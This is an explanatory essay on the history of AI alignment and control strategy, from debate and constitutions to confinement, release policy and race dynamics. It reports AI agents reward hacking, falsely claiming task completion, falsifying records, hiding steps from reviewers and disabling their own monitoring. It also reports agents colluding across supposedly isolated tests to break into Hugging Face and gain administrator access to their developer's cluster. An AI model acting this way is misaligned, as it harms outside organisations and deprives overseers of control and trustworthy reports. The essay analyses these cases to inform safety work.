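Human comparisons are only as reliable as the judgment of the people making them. Most people can't tell whether a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is good, and they would have the same difficulty judging a superintelligence's work in every field. Researchers have proposed two main ways to use AI to help people judge AI.

In debate, two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, describes the hope that if one copy slips in a subtle error, the other will expose and explain it. Amplification breaks a question that is too hard to judge into easier ones. For example, a person who can't review a huge program might judge reports from AI assistants that have examined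 each part. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, add that it is also difficult to combine the answers to easier questions. Suppose each of ten tests misses a dangerous fault half the time. All ten will miss it about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but half the time if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no good way to deal with such shared errors.

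### Written principles

Companies also train models on written principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". Pachocki says that an evaluator, usually another AI, judges whether a model's actions fit such a document, and that judgment determines the model's reward.

This looks like a return to direct specification, which Bostrom thought hazardous. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein considered it implausible that anyone could write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. Language models have weakened that objection, because they can read ordinary prose and fill in much of what it leaves unsaid. But Soares and Fallenstein also warned that understanding an intention is different from adopting it, just as people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception.

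Pachocki says that rewarding a model for following written principles works very well on average but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. In a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training.

Developers can also train a model on texts that encourage a well-behaved character. But Pachocki says that enough later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how lessons from training carry over to new situations, and Pachocki thinks it probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. The company relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, but its evaluations indicate that this method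 is becoming less dependable. MIRI's agenda was meant to avoid this situation, in which systems work for reasons their builders don't fully understand.

### When models learn to chase the reward

Reward hacking began as a thought experiment about a robot, but language models now do it. Bowkis and colleagues report results from the companies' own tests, which used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. Because most real tasks are possible, these figures show how the models tend to behave when honesty and a good score conflict rather than how often they cheat in ordinary use.

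*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined whether learning to cheat affects a model's behavior more widely. The experimenters trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks where they could learn to reward hack, and tested them separately for misalignment. Misalignment rose clearly at about the time that models began to hack, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

The experimenters then tried to break the link between reward hacking and wider misalignment. In one version, they used training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, so that a model could hack without learning that it was misbehaving. These models hacked but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. In another version, they trained a model on invented documents to make it believe that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this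 belief even in a debate and under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. The result suggests that a model's ability to state and defend a principle does not prove that the principle governs what it learns, although the experiment did not test a company's constitution.

### Having AI do the research

OpenAI responded to the limits of human supervision by planning to automate the search for better methods. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI planned to train this researcher with AI-assisted feedback, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them. It hoped to solve the core technical problems of aligning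 superintelligence within four years. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024, but the idea of automating alignment research survived.

Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, gives automation a smaller role, as a way to speed up alignment research rather than the main aim. They considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and doubted that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time, so they favoured methods that developers could quickly add to existing training. The plan assumes that capability will not jump without a similar jump in computing power or research effort, so developers can test each method before they need it for a much stronger system. They left new risks from superintelligence for later work.

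OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also do alignment research. But it admits that it does not yet know how to keep AI systems aligned while reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

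Anthropic has tested automated alignment research on small problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

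But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas outside the original test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also gamed the experiment. On a set of maths problems, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on larger models. They beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. The conditions favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas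 after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

### The problem of circularity

A developer that uses AI to solve alignment seems to need an aligned AI already. Soares and Fallenstein saw this problem in 2014 and were willing to leave much of the later work to smarter machines, but not research on making an AI accept correction, because an AI with reasons to deceive its makers can't be trusted to do that research. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's programme, said in a 2023 interview with AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that a key task was working out how to align the automated researcher itself.

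The usual reply is that the first automated researcher need not be superintelligent. People can check a system of roughly human ability, then use it to help align a slightly stronger one, which then helps align the next. If each step is small enough, nobody has to align a superintelligence from scratch.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the first system is not secretly working against its makers, because alignment research depends on judgments that people make badly and cannot easily check. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from substitutes such as honesty tests.

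AI might make these judgments less reliable. When AIs are trained to produce research that looks right to human reviewers, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Other sciences correct bad judgments through repeated testing, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But if a judgment about a superintelligence is wrong, the test that reveals the mistake could cause a disaster.

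The small-steps reply therefore answers only part of the objection, because it makes deliberate sabotage by the first system less likely but doesn't give people a way to recognise a mistaken conclusion about the next one. Anthropic's experiments don't settle this, because they used problems with automatic scores. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because they are safer to automate. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward, both still unsolved. One is to train AI on research that people can check and to predict how well its skill will transfer. The other is to improve AI-assisted supervision.

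### Why MIRI stopped expecting to succeed in time

MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, though it never announced that its 2014 agenda was wrong. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed". After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023, while keeping a small team on the theoretical work.

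Its main reason was a lack of time. MIRI thought the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Politicians and the public were also more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected, so an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seemed less hopeless than before. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

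Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. She argued that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term, and that it should do more experimental work, including on safety standards. A reader of the strategy update argued for continuing for a different reason, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the central problem, many of them with similar assumptions. On that view, the lack of progress is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved.

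## Were AI systems kept away from the outside world?

Confinement is a fallback for developers who can't yet tell whether a system's goals are good. No training method gives them that assurance, but companies still connected their products to the web, and then to people's computers and accounts. They used isolation mainly for training and testing, and it failed there in 2026.

### The case for a system that only answers

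In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom offered oracle AI, which only answers questions, as a compromise. They did so because giving a superintelligence reliably good goals had proved harder than expected, and an oracle might be of some use even if its goals were flawed. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be dangerous.

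They worried mainly that an oracle might persuade its readers to release it. They suggested limiting it to plain text, since a face or a voice would give it more ways to win sympathy. They also suggested resetting it after each question so that it could not gradually persuade the same person over many conversations.

Yudkowsky had already explored this worry by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were sure nothing could make them let it out. The first two both let him out. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge what changed the volunteers' minds.

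A second difficulty is that even a well-guarded oracle must affect the world to be useful, because somebody has to act on its answers. If a laboratory asks it for a drug design and then makes the drug, the oracle has affected the world outside its computer. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that fences work better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own.

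Researchers later tried to remove the incentive to manipulate. In one design, a device hides a random few of the oracle's answers from everyone, scores them against what happens, and rewards the oracle only for those answers. An oracle that predicts next month's wheat price then gains nothing from an answer that moves the market, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the answer. But this works only for questions that a machine can score without a person seeing the answer, which rules out most requests for a plan or an invention.

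### From answering to acting

In June 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had tested the company's chatbot LaMDA, had come to believe that it was sentient and had invited a lawyer to represent it. LaMDA was far below superintelligence, and nothing suggests that it was trying to escape. Still, Lemoine took action in the world on its behalf, the step that Armstrong and colleagues feared.

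OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, somewhat resembled an oracle because it exchanged text with its users and could not look anything up online. But the old proposals called for a few careful people to handle an oracle's answers, while OpenAI let anyone sign up and use ChatGPT's answers as they liked, including by running code it wrote.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announced web browsing and connections to other companies' services, the first big step in giving AI systems access to the outside world. The commercial reason was that a model limited to its training data lacked recent and personal information and could not book a flight or order groceries. OpenAI also gave a safety reason. A model able to consult sources might invent fewer facts and could show users where its claims came from. OpenAI let the browser read pages but not submit forms, because it thought transactions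 carried more risk.

That restriction applied only to OpenAI's own product. Within weeks, an independent programmer released Auto-GPT, free software that connected GPT-4 to the web and had it plan and carry out a series of steps. Isolating a company's own chatbot doesn't stop customers who buy access to the model from connecting it to the outside world themselves.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. It could use ordinary office software without a special connection to each program. Anthropic argued in *Developing a computer use model* (2024) that it was better to introduce this ability while models were still fairly weak, so that people could find problems before they became more serious. Anthropic had kept the model off the internet while training it to use a computer.

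This is a serious argument, and it reverses the order of the early oracle proposals, which would keep a system isolated until people had reason to trust it. Anthropic wanted to release weak systems first so that people could learn what went wrong. That approach depends on someone being willing to restrict access again if the results are bad.

OpenAI's Operator, which followed in January 2025, used a web browser on its user's behalf and asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, about three and a half years after it had considered it too risky to let ChatGPT's browser fill in a form. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes Dots as able to browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. They now come with a $20-a-month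 subscription.

### What agents did in 2026

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

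The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked.

No person told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to get a passing score, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI says a primary cause was that agents looked for solutions online. METR thinks that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer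 would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The fear in 2012 was that an AI would persuade its human guard to let it out of confinement. In July 2026, AI agents persuaded each other, with no human standing guard. One agent hesitated because it recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation to carry on. Some agents refused to take part and left.

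OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

METR's account is the best outside evidence, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts. Each was extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigation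 did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

Other cases emerged over the following months. In September the Australian government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October 2026). In two further cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026).

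Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they were offline in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of a closed environment. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

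In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its practice.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases that were milder but closer to ordinary work. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access restriction, and run commands on someone else's server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

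### Is this the old advice again?

Both companies responded by restoring some of the isolation. OpenAI built stronger barriers between its riskier experiments and the internet. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

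At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests without internet access by default. It also asked testers to confirm the isolation before each evaluation, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and check that a task is possible before setting it. Anthropic had earlier set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both companies also paused some training, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither was stopping entirely.

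In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the company will restore access only when it is confident that it can control its agents.

That condition closely resembles the old advice, because the system stays confined until people have reason to let it out. But the suspension applies to tests, and customers still use Claude on the live web. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because to learn what a model can do without safeguards, testers of dangerous abilities often switch off the ones that protect ordinary users. OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, and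 found that they could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The case is weaker for the October incidents, some of which came from Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. Sizov also reports that Anthropic admitted its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and operating a computer. Fully returning to the early advice would have meant limiting these skills in products as well, although they are what make an agent worth buying.

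Isolation also makes a test less informative, because a model that behaves well offline may behave differently when it can reach real websites. A model told that it is in a simulation may also explain away signs that its targets are real. Anthropic suspects that this happened in the incidents involving Claude. It now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the isolation fails, instead of telling a model that it has no access.

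### Impractical, or never tried?

One view is that confinement was never practical. Customers pay for systems that do things, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had predicted that owners would be tempted to let an oracle act. Even a test environment usually needs some connection to the outside. OpenAI's agents, for example, had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a route to it. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents still got out through flaws that nobody had known about, the kind of weakness Bostrom had warned about.

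The opposing view is that the failures of 2026 are evidence about poorly guarded confinement, since hardly anyone tried the kind that the early writers described. Those writers imagined a single system that communicated through a narrow channel while people watched it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that shared a service, and that it did not run its usual monitoring of their reasoning on these tests. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

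The second view is more convincing for testing. The companies put several of the missing precautions in place within weeks, which suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle. The first view is stronger for products, because an assistant needs access to its owner's email to answer it, and a company that confined its assistant would lose customers to one that didn't.

Neither view implies that confinement could control a superintelligence, and most early supporters of confinement never thought it could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped even though they were well short of superintelligent and got in each other's way.

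## How did developers decide what to publish and release?

Developers can share their research, their code, the trained model or only the model's answers. The early writers disagreed about how much to share. Over the next decade, the leading companies published less about their methods but let far more people use their models.

### Secrecy or openness

Publishing AI research openly could spread power and let outsiders look for mistakes, but it could also give dangerous methods to careless developers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found people both inside and outside the AI safety community divided over how open to be. Many feared leaving a few people to build AGI and choose its values.

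OpenAI initially favoured openness. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (reprinted in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*), and they encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code. Elon Musk, one of its backers, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have far more power than everyone else.

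Bostrom weighed such arguments in 2017. His main worry was that sharing code and algorithms would narrow the gap between competitors, since they would then differ only in computing power and data. A leading team might have a working system but need another six months to build and test its controls. It could take that time and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were one month. A control that made the system run a hundred times slower would raise the same problem.

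He also doubted that having many AIs would make them safe. They might keep each other in check, but AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw. He argued that free algorithms would not necessarily spread power either. If computing power was the bottleneck, free algorithms would favour governments and people who were already rich. If the last missing piece was an idea, a small group could win by adding it to everyone else's published work.

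Openness could also let outsiders help with safety. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clear feedback about whether it works. Bostrom therefore wanted developers to be open about their safety techniques, goals and plans, but was much warier of openness about code and basic methods. He added that a developer could start open and close up later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the benefits.

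OpenAI's leaders were already considering becoming less open in January 2016, when co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that this would make sense as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI did not publish the email until 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

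### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason was that nobody could tell in advance which ideas about alignment would also make AI more capable. MIRI illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so a safety idea of this kind would be harmless to share. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it could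 take years to find out which.

The other reasons were more practical. MIRI thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, because they no longer avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish.

MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems. The policy also made the institute's progress hard for outsiders to judge. When MIRI reported two years later that its newer research had largely failed, other researchers had seen little of the work and could not easily learn from its mistakes. MIRI accepted real disadvantages for the sake of secrecy, but it had no product to sell and so gave up no revenue.

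### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a compromise with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million because it was concerned that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

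The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the May version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the August version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

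That result doesn't settle whether the caution was worthwhile. GPT-2 may have been harmless from the start, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI could not have kept the full model from the public much longer anyway. In August, two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

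The staged release of GPT-2 is weak evidence that OpenAI would be as cautious when delaying a release hurt its business, since GPT-2 was a research project and the company lost no sales by waiting.

### Release as a safety method

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access to it through an interface for programmers. The company said that the income would pay for research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. Keeping the model private served both safety and profit, because a company that publishes a model can no longer control how people use it or charge them for using it.

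OpenAI extended this arrangement to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training data and how the company had built it, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly.

By then OpenAI had a different argument for openness, which applied to products instead of methods. It favored iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. In February 2023 OpenAI argued that people and institutions would adapt better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one, and that its own staff could learn from many small steps instead of having to get one large step right. It added that the balance between the benefits and risks of release might shift at some point,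 in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous release.

OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. Before it released GPT-3, the company worried most about political disinformation. The misuse it found at scale included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which it could hardly have learned in a laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the model flatter users too much. This case also counts against the method, since some of the company's testers had felt before the release that something was off about the model. OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and feedback from trial users were favourable.

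The argument is strongest for faults that appear early and do limited damage. It doesn't help much with a system that behaves well only while it is weak, the case that worried Bostrom.

Another reply is that releases intensify competition. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022 but initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed. ChatGPT had done much to narrow that gap. Anthropic therefore held back until a rival's release made doing so largely pointless, and each company could truthfully say that its own next step was small.

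### A company that planned to release nothing

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a company on the opposite principle. Safe Superintelligence described itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, with a safe superintelligence as its only product. It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that having no product cycles would protect it from commercial pressure. When the company launched that June, Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders had not made clear how they would cover its costs and earn a return for investors.

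In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan. "Maybe," he answered. He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because it was valuable for people to see powerful AI out in the world. He thought that reading essays about future AI could not compare with watching a system do something, and that even most people who work on AI can't really imagine what is coming.

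Patel argued for release on the grounds that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, so the question was what to release first. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. On this view, nobody can finish a superintelligence in the laboratory, because much of its learning happens after release. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

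This was a considerable change of mind, especially since his company, with $3 billion and no customers, was in an unusually good position to wait. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion that August and reported that the company might soon show a product.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, goes further than selling access, because anyone can then run or alter the model. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it to the public within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and permitted most commercial uses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Bostrom had similarly suggested that outsiders would help with safety.

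Once a developer has released an open model, it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. In 2023 a team at Palisade Research undid most of the safety training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to make open.

By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, were publishing strong models too. The best open models of 2026 are Chinese. In late 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated that the average gap was about three months. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. In December 2026 open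 models are still some months behind.

The gap roughly limits how long a closed company can keep a dangerous ability from the public. Open models may offer something similar within a year, unless their developers also withhold it. The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare.

### Less time to test

Iterative deployment also depends on developers checking each model before they release it and telling outsiders what they found. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers less than a week with its newer models. METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, had three weeks to test one of them, o3, and described its results as preliminary. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may be true of routine checks, but one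 person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Some companies also published safety reports late or not at all. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on the abilities and limits of all significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the initial version experimental, and published its first, short report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. The promise had reached the second grade of uptake, written policy, but companies did not reliably keep it when they were in a hurry.

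### Withholding returns

Testing before release cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier, while its developer is using it. GPT-4 finished its initial training about seven months before its public release. Companies now rely on new models to write code and do research, so an unreleased model may already have access to important systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test.

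In 2026 developers also began to hold back finished models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could fix important software first. Limiting access cost Anthropic more than it had cost OpenAI with GPT-2, because Anthropic had many customers who would have paid for the model.

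Other restricted releases followed. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Its plan for the Astra model in September was narrower. OpenAI would release the model broadly but initially give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Withholding only a model's most dangerous abilities costs a company much less than withholding the whole model, provided that the restrictions work.

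Companies have also begun to withhold discoveries made by their models. As late as July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

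On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings. They said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

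The companies therefore disclosed what their AI can do, but not how. Bostrom had expected openness about capabilities to have mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but might also intensify a race. In this case, it gives other organisations a reason to replace vulnerable systems, but other researchers also learn that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, so secrecy can only give organisations more time to replace the vulnerable systems. Newer standards that rely on different mathematics are already available as replacements. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and organisations that take longer will need the methods to stay secret for longer.

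## Why did the advice to avoid a race not prevent one?

Several people who later ran AI companies had taken the early warnings about a race seriously. But they tended to conclude that someone more trustworthy should enter the race, which added a competitor each time. Competitors influenced many release decisions, including Anthropic's decision to release Claude.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make AI more dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works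 with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Teams' abilities range from 0 to µ, so a larger µ makes ability matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which would rarely change the winner if µ were 10 but could outweigh any difference in ability if µ were 0.5.

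Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

**No information.** Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team gains ε*se*/µ.
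- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The team loses ε/*n*.

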